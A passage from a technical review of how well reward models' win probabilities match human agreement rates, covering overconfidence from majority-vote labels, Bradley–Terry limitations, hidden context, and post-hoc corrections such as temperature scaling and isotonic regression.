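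The probabilities barely differ between agreed and contested pairs. On MultiPref, both models were slightly more confident on the most contested pairs than on the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were 2 or 3 points less confident. These groups are small (the MultiPref test set has 127 agreed pairs and 74 of the most contested kind), so differences of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference.

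The AUROC, which measures how well small margins pick out the most contested pairs, leads to the same conclusion. The single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where random margins would give 0.5. *Diverging Preferences* calls this slightly worse than random, but with 74 contested pairs among 500, chance alone would often produce values from about 0.43 to 0.57. Only Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, at 0.40, falls outside that range, so its margins probably tend to be larger on contested pairs. For the other models, the margin is uninformative about disagreement.

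The problem extends beyond the researchers' own small models, which were fitted to a few thousand pairs. Nemotron and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, two larger public reward models that were not trained for this study, also show it. Skywork assigned the response it preferred an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed and 76% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Its AUROC was 0.49.

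Language models used as judges behave similarly. The researchers prompted one to compare the responses in each pair and counted how often it declared a winner. On MultiPref, it did so for 73% of the pairs on which people agreed, 74% of those on which they diverged, and only 43% of ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 65%, 57% and 52%, so the judge declared a winner slightly less often when people disagreed. Because a judge doesn't turn a margin into a probability, these results suggest that the Bradley–Terry formula isn't the only cause.

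The lower confidence on ties suggests that the margins partly measure how easily the responses can be told apart. *Beyond the Binary* (Jin, Kirk and He) distinguishes two situations in which people disagree about the preferred response: the prompt allows several correct answers, or the responses are hard to tell apart. Reward models seem to handle the second situation fairly well, since two nearly identical responses will get nearly identical scores almost automatically. But the two answers about necklaces are easy to tell apart, so their scores need not be close. A model that has learned to favour detail will give the long answer a large margin, although some people would much rather read the short one.

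### Poor discrimination or overconfidence?

The flat averages alone don't prove that the models are wrong. Suppose that for every pair, 80% of people prefer the favoured response. A perfect model would give that response a probability of 80% every time, and chance would determine which pairs got a dissenting vote. The average probability would then be the same for agreed and contested pairs and the AUROC would be 0.5, just as for the real models.

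This can't be the whole explanation, because contested pairs are partly predictable. The same researchers trained a reward model to predict a variance as well as a mean score, and it identified contested pairs in MultiPref with an AUROC of 0.62, well outside the range that chance would usually produce. The text and annotations therefore contained information about which pairs were contested, but the single-score models' margins didn't reflect it, which is a failure of discrimination.

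Whether the models are also overconfident is harder to tell from groups defined by votes, because choosing pairs where someone dissented biases the comparison. In MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the favourite in contested pairs an average probability of 80%, but a favourite can have at most three of the four votes in such a pair, or 75%. If the true rate were 80% in every pair and nobody called a tie, the favourite would win only 66% of the votes in the pairs with a dissenter. A perfect model would still give it 80%, and so would look overconfident by 14 points.

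Comparing all pairs at once avoids this bias. *Diverging Preferences* reports the average probability for the favourite over the whole test set and the model's accuracy against every annotator's label. These two numbers should match in a calibrated model.

| Model | Average probability for the favourite | Accuracy on individual labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 76.2% | 66.3% | 9.9 points |
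| MultiPref, every label | 64.7% | 64.8% | −0.1 points |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 72.5% | 68.3% | 4.2 points |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 68.8% | 67.8% | 1.0 point |

The models trained on majority labels are overconfident about which response an individual annotator will choose. This is clearly true on MultiPref and probably true on HelpSteer2, where the gap is about twice the standard error. The models trained on every label are about right on average.

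This comparison is rough, partly because the paper defines accuracy by the response that annotators chose, which presumably leaves out tied votes. If each tie counted as half a win for the favourite, the observed rates would move towards 50% and all four models would look more overconfident. Matching averages also don't establish calibration at every level of confidence, since a model could be overconfident at large margins and underconfident at small ones.

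*Diverging Preferences* argues that a reward model should treat a contested pair as a tie, or at least give the response it prefers a smaller advantage than on an agreed pair. But if the target is the agreement rate, only an even split should be a tie. In a group that mixes 3-to-1 and 2-to-2 splits, an average prediction of 66% from the models trained on every label could be about right.

The 67% that the same model gave on agreed MultiPref pairs is harder to defend, because nobody rejected the majority's choice on those pairs. If the model's favourite was the agreed response in, say, 85% of them, the model was underconfident by 18 points. Overconfidence on contested pairs and underconfidence on agreed ones can occur together, and when they cancel, the model looks well calibrated on average. Dividing all the margins by a constant wouldn't help, because it would lower the confidence on both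 groups.

### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues tested a larger set of reward models on RewardBench 2, where the target is the one right response out of four. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model and measured the ECE of the probability of ranking first. A response that scores 2 points higher than each of the other three has a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or 71%, of ranking first, compared with an 88% probability of beating any one of them. They left out the "Ties" category because it doesn't have a single right response.

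Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Of the benchmark scores that Thies and colleagues compared with ECE, the overall leaderboard score correlated with it most strongly, though imperfectly. Among the individual categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and "Focus", which tests whether the model detects off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that quality varies gradually in safety and focus, so confidence can vary with it, whereas one small error can ruin a mathematical solution.

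They take the results as a sign that calibration measures something meaningful beyond accuracy. But some of the correlation is automatic, because a model that is always nearly certain has an ECE close to its error rate. Comparing models of similar accuracy would be more informative, as would subtracting the ECE that each model would have if it were always certain.

A poor result can also come from the units of the score. Treating a margin as log-odds is reasonable for a Bradley–Terry model, but if a reward model was trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5, the differences between its scores need not be on that scale. Such a model could rank the four responses well and still have a high ECE.

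The more basic limit is that this test measures whether a model picks the right answer, not how often people agree. A model that predicted people's split perfectly could look underconfident on it, just as the oracle of Baan and colleagues did against majority labels. A low ECE on RewardBench 2 is evidence that a model's confidence tracks correctness, which is useful for mathematics or code, but it is weak evidence that the model's probabilities match human agreement when both responses are acceptable.

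### How a calibrated model can miss disagreement

The good calibration that Bai and colleagues found is compatible with margins that don't reveal disagreement. Calibration doesn't guarantee that people disagree more about pairs at 60% than about pairs at 80%, because a model can be unsure about a pair on which people agree.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 60% chance that people will prefer its higher-scored response on 100 pairs, and an 80% chance on another 100. Everyone prefers the higher-scored response on 60 of the first 100 pairs, and everyone prefers the other response on the remaining 40. On each of the second 100 pairs, four in five people prefer the higher-scored response. With one vote per pair, the higher-scored response wins about 60% of the first 100 and 80% of the second, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But people are unanimous on every 60% pair and divided on every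 80% pair, so using probabilities closer to 50% to identify contested pairs would give an AUROC of 0.

Real reward models are less extreme, but the same mechanism probably affects them. The models in *Diverging Preferences* matched only 65% to 68% of individual labels, and they often had small margins on pairs where the annotators agreed. Many of those margins must reflect the model's uncertainty about what people like. They are mixed in with the small margins on near-identical responses, while contested pairs that differ in length or format can have large margins.

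The choice of training labels also helps explain why the results differ. Bai and colleagues trained and tested their models on individual choices, and the predicted probabilities were about right on average. The same was true in the audit of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 for models trained on every label. The clear overconfidence appeared in models that were trained on majority verdicts and then tested on individual choices.

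The evidence is limited. The 2022 curves cover one company's models and a small pool of workers, and the comparison of averages covers four models with about 500 test pairs each. It does support averaging the probabilities of a model trained on individual choices to estimate the share of pairs in which people will prefer the higher-scoring response, provided that the pairs and the people resemble those in the training data. Developers need something other than a small margin to find the pairs that people disagree about.

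## Why do the probabilities come out wrong?

The log loss is lowest when a reward model's implied win probabilities equal the agreement rates, so the objective itself doesn't favour overconfidence. The errors come from the data and the form of the model. Most pairs have only one vote, dataset builders often merge or discard votes, and a single score per response can't represent every pattern of preferences. Researchers have tested how merging votes affects language reward models, but the evidence for most of the other causes is mathematical or indirect.

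### When the log loss works

Training on individual choices pushes the implied win probability p̂ towards the agreement rate q, where the average log loss is lowest. At any other p̂, the average loss exceeds that minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p̂) = q ln(q/p̂) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p̂)).

If 70% of people prefer A, for example, a model that predicts 95% adds an avoidable 0.32 to the loss.

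*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends this to a whole dataset, showing that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average divergence over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears. If some set of scores reproduces all the agreement rates, minimising the loss recovers those rates for the pairs in the data. This result assumes unlimited data and does not cover pairs that never appear. If no set of scores reproduces all the rates, minimising the loss gives the closest fit by the same weighted average, so the pairs that appear most often influence the fit most.

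### One vote per pair

With a single vote, as with a majority label, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin is optimal. The slope of the loss is −1/(1 + e^m), which is −0.5 at a margin of 0, −0.047 at 3 and −0.0025 at 6. Training therefore always favours a larger margin, though less strongly as the margin grows.

If training moved the margin directly down this slope from zero, the margin m after time t would satisfy m + e^m = 1 + t. It would reach 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, which correspond to win probabilities of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. If 70% of people prefer A, there is also a 30% chance that the one vote went to B, in which case the margin grows in the wrong direction.

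A reward model doesn't have a separate margin for each pair, however. Suppose the network treats 100 pairs alike, each with one vote, and the longer response won 70 of them. The total loss is then lowest at a margin of 0.85, the correct value for a 70% agreement rate. One vote per pair is therefore enough as long as the network learns from many similar pairs together. The probabilities can come out wrong when the network is flexible enough to fit each vote separately, which is easier when it has already trained on the same pairs in an earlier pass through the data.

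*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People prefer option 1 to either alternative 73% of the time. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. The fitted margin between options 1 and 2 will be close to 1, while the margin between options 1 and 3 will be infinite. There is a 27% chance that the infinite margin favours option 3, in which case a policy that maximises the score will choose the wrong option.

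In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reward model's loss on held-out data can get worse after one pass through the training data. Zhu and colleagues wanted to explain this, and reproduced it with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They took prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but replaced the human choices with choices simulated from the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The held-out loss started to rise after one or two passes.

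Growing overconfidence would produce this result, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment didn't measure calibration, and the loss could also have risen because the models got worse at ranking responses. The simulated votes also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, while human votes may not.

Collecting enough votes to estimate each pair's agreement rate would solve the problem, but each pair would need many votes. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that estimating a rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 81 votes if the true rate is 70% and 97 if it is 50%.

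### Majority labels

If 70% of people prefer response A, A wins a majority vote among three people 78% of the time: all three choose A 34.3% of the time, and exactly two do 44.1% of the time. With five voters, A wins 84% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar pairs with majority-vote labels will therefore learn to predict 78% or 84% instead of 70%.

| Agreement rate | Correct margin | Majority of three | Margin | Majority of five | Margin |
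|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.61 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 78% | 1.29 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 90% | 2.15 | 94% | 2.79 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 97% | 3.55 | 99% | 4.75 |

Taking the majority vote of three people multiplies every margin in the table by 1.5 to 1.6, and using five people multiplies it by 1.9 to 2.2. For a given number of voters, the distortion is therefore close to multiplying all the scores by a constant. The distortion grows with the number of voters, and for pairs near an even split the factor is about 4 with 25 voters. Collecting more votes and keeping only the winner makes the labels a more reliable guide to the majority, but less informative about how many people disagree.

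In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove a general version of this for a simple classifier. They assume that all voters share one linear rule and vote independently, with probabilities given by the logistic function. A model trained on every vote recovers both the rule and its scale, while one trained on majority labels recovers the rule but has a scale that grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters.

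Their smallest experiment uses 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 votes on each. They trained classifiers on 1 to 35 of the votes per photograph and compared the log-odds of the predictions with the log-odds of the vote shares. Training on every vote gave clearly lower calibration error and better accuracy than training on majority labels. In theory, majority labels still have one advantage. If the voters don't follow the assumed curve, the rule learned from majority labels keeps getting more precise as voters are added, while the rule learned from individual votes stops getting more precise.

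Training on majority labels is the cause of overconfidence with the most direct support from language reward models. In *Diverging Preferences*, it left the MultiPref model about 10 points overconfident about individual choices, while training on every label brought the average gap close to zero. The formula predicts that switching from every label to majority labels should multiply the log-odds by roughly 1.5 to 2 with three to five voters. The log-odds of the average prediction grew by a factor of about 1.9 for MultiPref, which roughly fits, and about 1.2 for HelpSteer2, which is less than predicted. Log-odds of an average are a rough measure. Training on every label also gives the model several times as many examples, so some of the difference may come from how closely each model fitted its training data.

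The same paper includes models that predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings without the Bradley–Terry formula. On pairs where annotators agreed, the average difference between the two predicted ratings was 1.57 after training on aggregated labels and 0.68 after training on every rating. On ties, the averages were 0.86 and 0.34. Aggregation therefore seems to make these models exaggerate differences too.

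### Leaving out contested pairs

Some dataset builders discard pairs on which annotators disagree, which can distort the probabilities more than majority voting does. Suppose again that 70% of people prefer A, and four people vote. A wins 65% of the time, B wins 8%, and the vote is tied 26%. If the builder discards ties, A wins 89% of the remaining cases, and the correct margin for the labels is 2.05 instead of 0.85.

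Keeping only unanimous votes inflates the margin even more. A then wins 97% of the remaining comparisons, which gives a margin of 3.39, four times the correct one. If each of n voters independently chooses A with probability q, the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are q^n to (1 − q)^n, so this filter multiplies the log-odds by n.

The filter can also remove whole kinds of pairs. If people often disagree when choosing between long and short answers, discarding contested pairs leaves few examples that would teach the model to give such pairs small margins. According to *Diverging Preferences*, Skywork and Nemotron were both trained on splits of HelpSteer2, whose released version leaves out the most contested pairs. Filtering may have contributed to their large margins on contested pairs, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' own models were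 trained on the contested pairs and still didn't distinguish them from agreed ones.

Lin and colleagues tested a different filter on language reward models. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, discarded the training pairs with the smallest margins, and trained a new model on the rest. As they discarded more pairs, accuracy stayed about the same but the average implied win probability rose. When they discarded pairs at random instead, the average fell. They call this average "calibrated accuracy" and treat a higher value as an improvement, but higher confidence without higher accuracy is an improvement only if the original model was underconfident.

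The mathematical argument for the filter compares the loss on a single label with the loss on the full split of votes. It assumes that the single label always matches the majority preference, which makes it closer to a majority label than to one person's vote. If the label is instead the vote of a randomly chosen person, the two losses are equal on average, so single votes add noise but no bias.

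A filter based on margins also doesn't remove quite the same pairs as one based on votes. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest margins, and on more than 50% in the fifth with the largest. Small margins were thus a modest guide to GPT-4's consistency, but in the human data they were almost no help in predicting whether people disagreed.

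### One score per response

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply because margins add. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for each pair. The model must then predict odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. More generally, Pukdee and colleagues state that each response must have a positive strength such that the odds between any two responses equal the ratio of their strengths.

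A population with two opposing tastes can easily break this condition. Let A be a long answer, B a medium one and C a short one. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the longer answer and 40% always prefer the shorter one. The agreement rate is then 60% for all three pairs, including A and C.

If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry fit gives 57% to A over B, 57% to B over C and 63% to A over C. The true rate is 60% for each pair, so the model is underconfident about the similar answers and overconfident about the very different ones. If annotators only compare answers of neighbouring lengths, the model can match both 60% rates exactly, but it then gives 69% to A over C. With six lengths instead of three, it would give the longest answer 88% against the shortest, although 40% of people still prefer the shortest.

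This would explain why reward models often give large margins to contested pairs that differ in length or detail, but so far only a derivation supports it. Each item in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 has two responses, and two scores can produce any agreement rate. The restriction matters for such data only because the network applies what it learns about features such as length to many prompts. Testing the explanation would require many votes on every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt.

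Preferences can also form cycles, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% win probability for every pair, which is underconfident by 17 percentage points.

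A dataset builder can guarantee that odds multiply correctly by drawing the chosen response from one source and the rejected response independently from another, such as a strong language model and a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model always fits such data, with each response's score equal to the log of the ratio between its probability under the first source and its probability under the second. But the win probability then estimates how likely it is that a response came from the first source, not what share of people would prefer it, so a model could fit these labels perfectly and still be badly calibrated to human agreement.

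### Hidden context

The two tastes in the length example are a case of hidden context, the term *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, or a momentary lapse of attention.

They prove that when every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. You can see why from the condition for the lowest loss. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores that they add to guarantee a solution, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of A must be zero:

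Σ σ(r(A) − r(X)) = Σ P(A preferred to X),

where both sums run over all the other responses X. The model's average predicted win rate for each response must therefore equal its actual average win rate. In the length example, the predictions of 57% and 63% for the long answer average 60%, which is correct, although both are wrong. Minimising the loss makes the averages right for each response but not for each pair.

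Hidden context doesn't always cause miscalibration. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. If 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves out the grants, a win probability of 80% is correct for a randomly drawn user. But it is far too high for low-income users, and it would no longer match the overall preference rate if the mix of users changed.

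Halpern and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons also aren't enough to recover the mix of tastes behind them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that recovering that mix requires rankings of at least three responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in Anthropic's data, where some workers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one about 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data alone. Pooling therefore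 affects what language reward models learn, but the study didn't measure calibration.

### Why some models are underconfident

Pooling data from groups with different preferences can make a reward model underconfident about each group. Suppose 90% of workers judging helpfulness prefer an answer to a borderline question, while 90% of workers judging harmlessness prefer a refusal. If the two groups contribute equally and nothing in the prompt reveals which group is judging, the best prediction is a 50% chance that a worker prefers the answer. A model that predicts this is underconfident by 40 points on each group's comparisons.

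On test data with the same mixture, though, 50% is exactly right. Bai and colleagues tested their models on held-out mixed data, so pooling alone doesn't explain the slight underconfidence they found. The task is also often clear from the prompt, since the harmlessness workers were trying to provoke harmful responses. The single score could still cause underconfidence if the two kinds of comparison push it in different directions, as in the example of the cycle.

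Stopping training early is another possible cause. If all responses start with equal scores, the margins start at zero and have to grow. Zhu and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, one gradient step gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. The margins then depend on the step size and the number of comparisons as well as on the agreement rate. In their example with three options, option 1 would have about 460 more wins than losses, so it would stay well ahead of option 3 even after losing the only comparison between the two. Early stopping therefore prevents the infinite margin, but if training stops too soon, the margins on pairs with many comparisons will be too small.

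A model can also be underconfident because its training labels are noisier than the test labels. If careful voters prefer A 90% of the time, but 10% of the training votes are mistakenly cast for the other response, the model learns to predict 82%. It will look calibrated against test votes with the same rate of mistakes, but underconfident against careful votes. To find out which of these causes affected Bai and colleagues' models, researchers would need separate calibration curves for helpfulness and harmlessness at several points during training.

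## Can rescaling the scores after training fix them?

Majority voting multiplies a reward model's margins by a roughly constant factor, so dividing the margins by a constant after training should correct most of the resulting miscalibration. This correction, called temperature scaling, takes little compute and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. In tests on other kinds of classifier, it usually removed most of the average miscalibration. However, it can't make a model better at recognising contested pairs, and it can increase overconfidence if developers fit the constant to majority labels.

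### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate classifiers. To apply it to a reward model, a developer keeps some pairs out of training and finds the constant T, called the temperature, that gives the lowest log loss on those pairs. The developer then divides every margin m by T:

p̂ = σ(m/T).

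A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. Suppose a model gives its preferred response a 90% probability in every pair, but people choose that response only 70% of the time. The model's margin is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the correct margin is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the best T is 2.20/0.85, or about 2.6. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of T would be about 0.2, or 1.4 percentage points in the corrected probability.

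Real models give many different probabilities, and temperature scaling has to adjust them all with the same constant, T. The table below applies it to the invented results from the earlier ECE example and treats every pair in a bin as if it had the bin's average prediction. The best T is 2.03.

| Pairs | Original prediction | Prediction after scaling | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 52% | 53% |
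| 200 | 65% | 58% | 60% |
| 200 | 75% | 63% | 66% |
| 200 | 85% | 70% | 72% |
| 300 | 96% | 83% | 81% |

ECE falls from 10.1 points to 2.0. The model is still slightly overconfident in the top bin and slightly underconfident in the others, because the top bin alone would need a T of 2.2 and the second bin a T of 1.5. Large margins have the most influence on the compromise. At the best T, the slope of the loss is zero:

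Σ m · (σ(m/T) − y) = 0,

where y is 1 if people chose the response with margin m and 0 if they didn't. Each pair's error therefore counts in proportion to its margin. The top bin holds 30% of the pairs in the example but has 57% of the weight.

Platt scaling fits σ(am + b), where m is the margin between the two responses' scores. Temperature scaling is the simpler version with a = 1/T and b = 0. For preference pairs, b has to be zero because swapping the responses reverses the sign of m and should change a 70% probability to 30%. If a developer fits b anyway on a dataset that always stores the chosen response first, b will grow without limit. Fitting T avoids this problem because the loss on a pair is the same whichever response comes first.

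Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of datasets and neural networks, mostly for classifying images. It lowered ECE in 18 of them, in one case from 16.5% to 1.3%. The exception was a set of news articles, where the network's ECE was already below 1%. On the only task with two classes, judging whether a film review is positive or negative, ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8%.

There is much less direct evidence for reward models. Thies and colleagues measured the ECE of public reward models but left correcting it to future work. *WildReward* applies a similar correction by fitting a logistic curve to margins, but it targets correct answers rather than agreement rates. More recently, *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested scaling on language models that decide whether content breaks safety rules. Every general-purpose model was overconfident. The best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling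 reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Since the best T varied so much between models, developers probably can't reuse a value from someone else's reward model.

We can roughly estimate T for one reward model from the audit in *Diverging Preferences*. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels assigned its preferred responses an average probability of 76%, but those preferences agreed with 66% of individual labels. If the score margin were the same for every pair, a T of 1.7 would close that gap.

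### What a single temperature can't fix

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the margins, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same. In policy training, it only weakens the scores relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Safety-Flag* describes a system that sends the least confident half of its decisions to a human reviewer. The error rate on the remaining half was 7 to 14 points lower than with random selection. Temperature scaling did not change this benefit, because the same decisions went to the reviewer.

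The Skywork reward model's average probability for the higher-scoring response was 76% on tied pairs and 84% on pairs where annotators agreed. Suppose the true rates are 55% and 90%. Correcting these averages requires a T of 5.7 for the tied pairs and 0.75 for the agreed pairs. If the two groups are equally common, the best single T is 1.27, which gives 71% and 79%. This reduces the error on the tied pairs from 21 points to 16, but increases the error on the agreed pairs from 6 points to 11. A T of 1.27 removes only about an eighth of the avoidable log loss.

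The models that had nearly equal margins on contested and agreed pairs are even harder to correct, because any correction that uses only the margin, however flexible, must give pairs with the same margin the same probability.

### Fitting to majority labels

Temperature scaling also depends on which labels the developer uses to fit T. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority labels lead to a T that is too low. When the model prefers the same response as the majority, the label agrees with the model even if 30% of people don't, so the loss on that item keeps falling as T falls. Items the model gets wrong push T up, but the fitted T is still lower than the one that fits people's actual votes.

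The voting formula from the previous section gives the size of this bias for a reward model that assigns 90% to every favourite when 70% of people agree.

| Labels used to fit T | Share of labels that match the favourite | Best T |
|---|---|---|
| One person's vote | 70% | 2.6 |
| Majority of 3 | 78% | 1.7 |
| Majority of 5 | 84% | 1.3 |
| Majority of 25 | 98% | 0.5 |

With 25 voters, the supposed correction raises the model's confidence from 90% to 98%, and the result would look perfectly calibrated on a held-out set with the same kind of labels. Tao and colleagues produced this effect in a small simulation with three clusters of points, where annotators split 70:30 on the middle cluster. Fitting T to majority labels gave T = 0.62. ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against individual annotators' labels.

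They then tested several remedies on two datasets of real votes. One has 10,000 small photographs with about 51 labels each, and the other has 3,113 sentence pairs for natural language inference with 100 labels each. The table gives ECE in percent for two networks on each dataset, measured against individual annotators' labels.

| Correction | Photographs, ResNet-50 | Photographs, ViT-B/16 | Sentences, RoBERTa | Sentences, DeBERTa |
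|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| T fitted to majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| T fitted to vote shares | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| T fitted to one vote per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| T fitted to softened majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |
| Isotonic regression on vote shares | 0.72 | 0.91 | 2.65 | 2.15 |

Fitting T to one randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as fitting it to all the votes. On the photographs, the best T for ResNet-50 was 2.03 with majority labels, 3.14 with single votes and 3.18 with vote shares. The noise in single votes averages out because T is one number fitted to thousands of items.

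ECE makes the improvement look larger than it is. For RoBERTa, switching from majority labels to vote shares cut ECE by more than two thirds but lowered the Brier score only from 0.537 to 0.520. An average calibration error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 or 0.02 to the Brier score, and rescaling can't remove the rest of the score.

The method with softened labels is for developers who have only majority labels. It calculates ε̄, the average probability the model gives to options other than the majority label, and spreads that much of the target evenly over all the options. With two options, the target for the majority's choice becomes 1 − ε̄/2. In the example with 90% predictions and 70% agreement, this method would give 71% with majorities of three, which is close to the correct 70%, but 95% with majorities of a very large crowd. The good result with three voters is a coincidence,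 because the amount of softening depends on the model's confidence and accuracy, not on how much people disagree. If the developer knows how many people voted on each pair, it would make more sense to choose the T at which the predicted agreement rates, put through the voting formula, best fit the majority labels.

The argument against majority labels applies directly to reward models, but the size of the improvements may not, since none of the datasets contain preferences between responses. Two further datasets in the study, both of skin diseases, have only simulated annotators. The study's largest overall reductions in ECE, 55% to 87% relative to a T fitted to majority labels, came from a method that recombines the scores of all the classes, but a pair of responses has only one margin and so nothing to recombine. The study supports fitting a reward model's T to individual choices. Developers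 whose datasets contain one person's choice per pair already do this, while those with several votes per pair need to keep the individual votes.

### Isotonic regression

Temperature scaling assumes that all margins are wrong by the same factor, while isotonic regression assumes only that a larger margin never means a lower probability. It finds the function with this property that has the smallest squared error on held-out pairs. The usual algorithm sorts the pairs by margin and compares neighbouring groups. Whenever a group with larger margins has a lower observed rate than the group before it, the algorithm merges them and gives both the combined rate. The result is a step function from margins to probabilities. In the earlier example with five bins, the observed rates already rise from bin to bin, so isotonic regression could match all five exactly.

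The probability that response A beats response B and the probability that B beats A also have to add up to 100%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, computes calibration error on a dataset that contains every pair in both orders with opposite labels. Fitting isotonic regression to such a dataset guarantees that the two rescaled probabilities add up to 100%.

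Isotonic regression's extra flexibility hasn't consistently helped. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling beat it on nearly all the image tasks, but results on text were mixed. On film reviews, isotonic regression reached an ECE of 1.65%, compared with 1.84% for temperature scaling. In Tao and colleagues' study, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than a single T in three of the four columns above, but a worse Brier score and log loss in all four. This may be partly because it adjusts only the probability of the top class, which wouldn't matter with two options. With pairs, though, if the favourite won every held-out pair above a certain margin, isotonic regression gives the favourite a 100% probability in all such pairs, and the log loss becomes infinite if the favourite later loses even one.

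Isotonic regression can also break the additivity that a single score per response requires. Suppose it maps a margin of 1 to 66% and a margin of 2 to 74%. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the corrected probabilities are 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 74% for A over C. But two margins that each correspond to 66% add up to 1.33, which corresponds to 79%, so no set of scores can produce all three probabilities. Among corrections that use the margin alone, only dividing it by a constant always preserves additivity. A developer can use isotonic regression to estimate win probabilities for pairs, but can't generally turn the result back into scores for training a policy.

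Breaking additivity can help when people's preferences aren't additive. In the earlier example of long, medium and short answers, isotonic regression would replace the reward model's 57% and 63% with the true rate of 60% for all three pairs. Temperature scaling would change nothing, because the scores already have the best scale.

### Different temperatures for different prompts

A correction needs information other than the margin to assign different probabilities to pairs with equal margins. A developer could fit one T to coding questions and another to requests for advice. If T depends only on the prompt, each response still has a single score, its original score divided by that prompt's T, so margins between responses to the same prompt still add up. This correction can improve discrimination because it can change the order of pairs from different prompts. If T depended on the two responses,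 for example on their difference in length, additivity could fail again.

Using a separate temperature for each type of prompt would address only part of the disagreement in MultiPref, because differences in length and detail between responses caused disagreement more often than ambiguous prompts did. Advice prompts, for example, would have the same temperature whether the two answers were similar or one was short and the other long.

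Small groups also make T less certain. In the example with 90% predictions and 70% agreement, the standard error of T would be about 0.7 with 100 pairs. *PACT* (2026) had this problem when it adjusted the temperature of a language model that picks one option from a list, based on the number of options and the length of the prompt. ECE on held-out data fell in all nine runs, but with only 226 examples for fitting, the estimated effects of the two features varied from run to run. *PACT* concludes that the improvement most likely came from the overall level of the temperature and that a single T is a reasonable default.

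Tao and colleagues tried predicting a separate temperature for each item from the network's outputs, such as the gap between its top two scores. When fitted to majority labels, this method was no better than a single temperature in any of eight tests. For DeBERTa, it raised ECE from 11.6% to 13.1%. They explain that these outputs reflect the model's uncertainty, which is only weakly related to disagreement among annotators.

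*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups the judgements by the values behind them, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, instead of grouping the prompts. Each group has its own scores and its own temperature in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model learns both during training. This could help with the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier. But each resulting probability applies to a particular group, so to predict the agreement rate in the whole population, a developer has to know how common each group is and average over them accordingly.

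### Calibrating to individual raters

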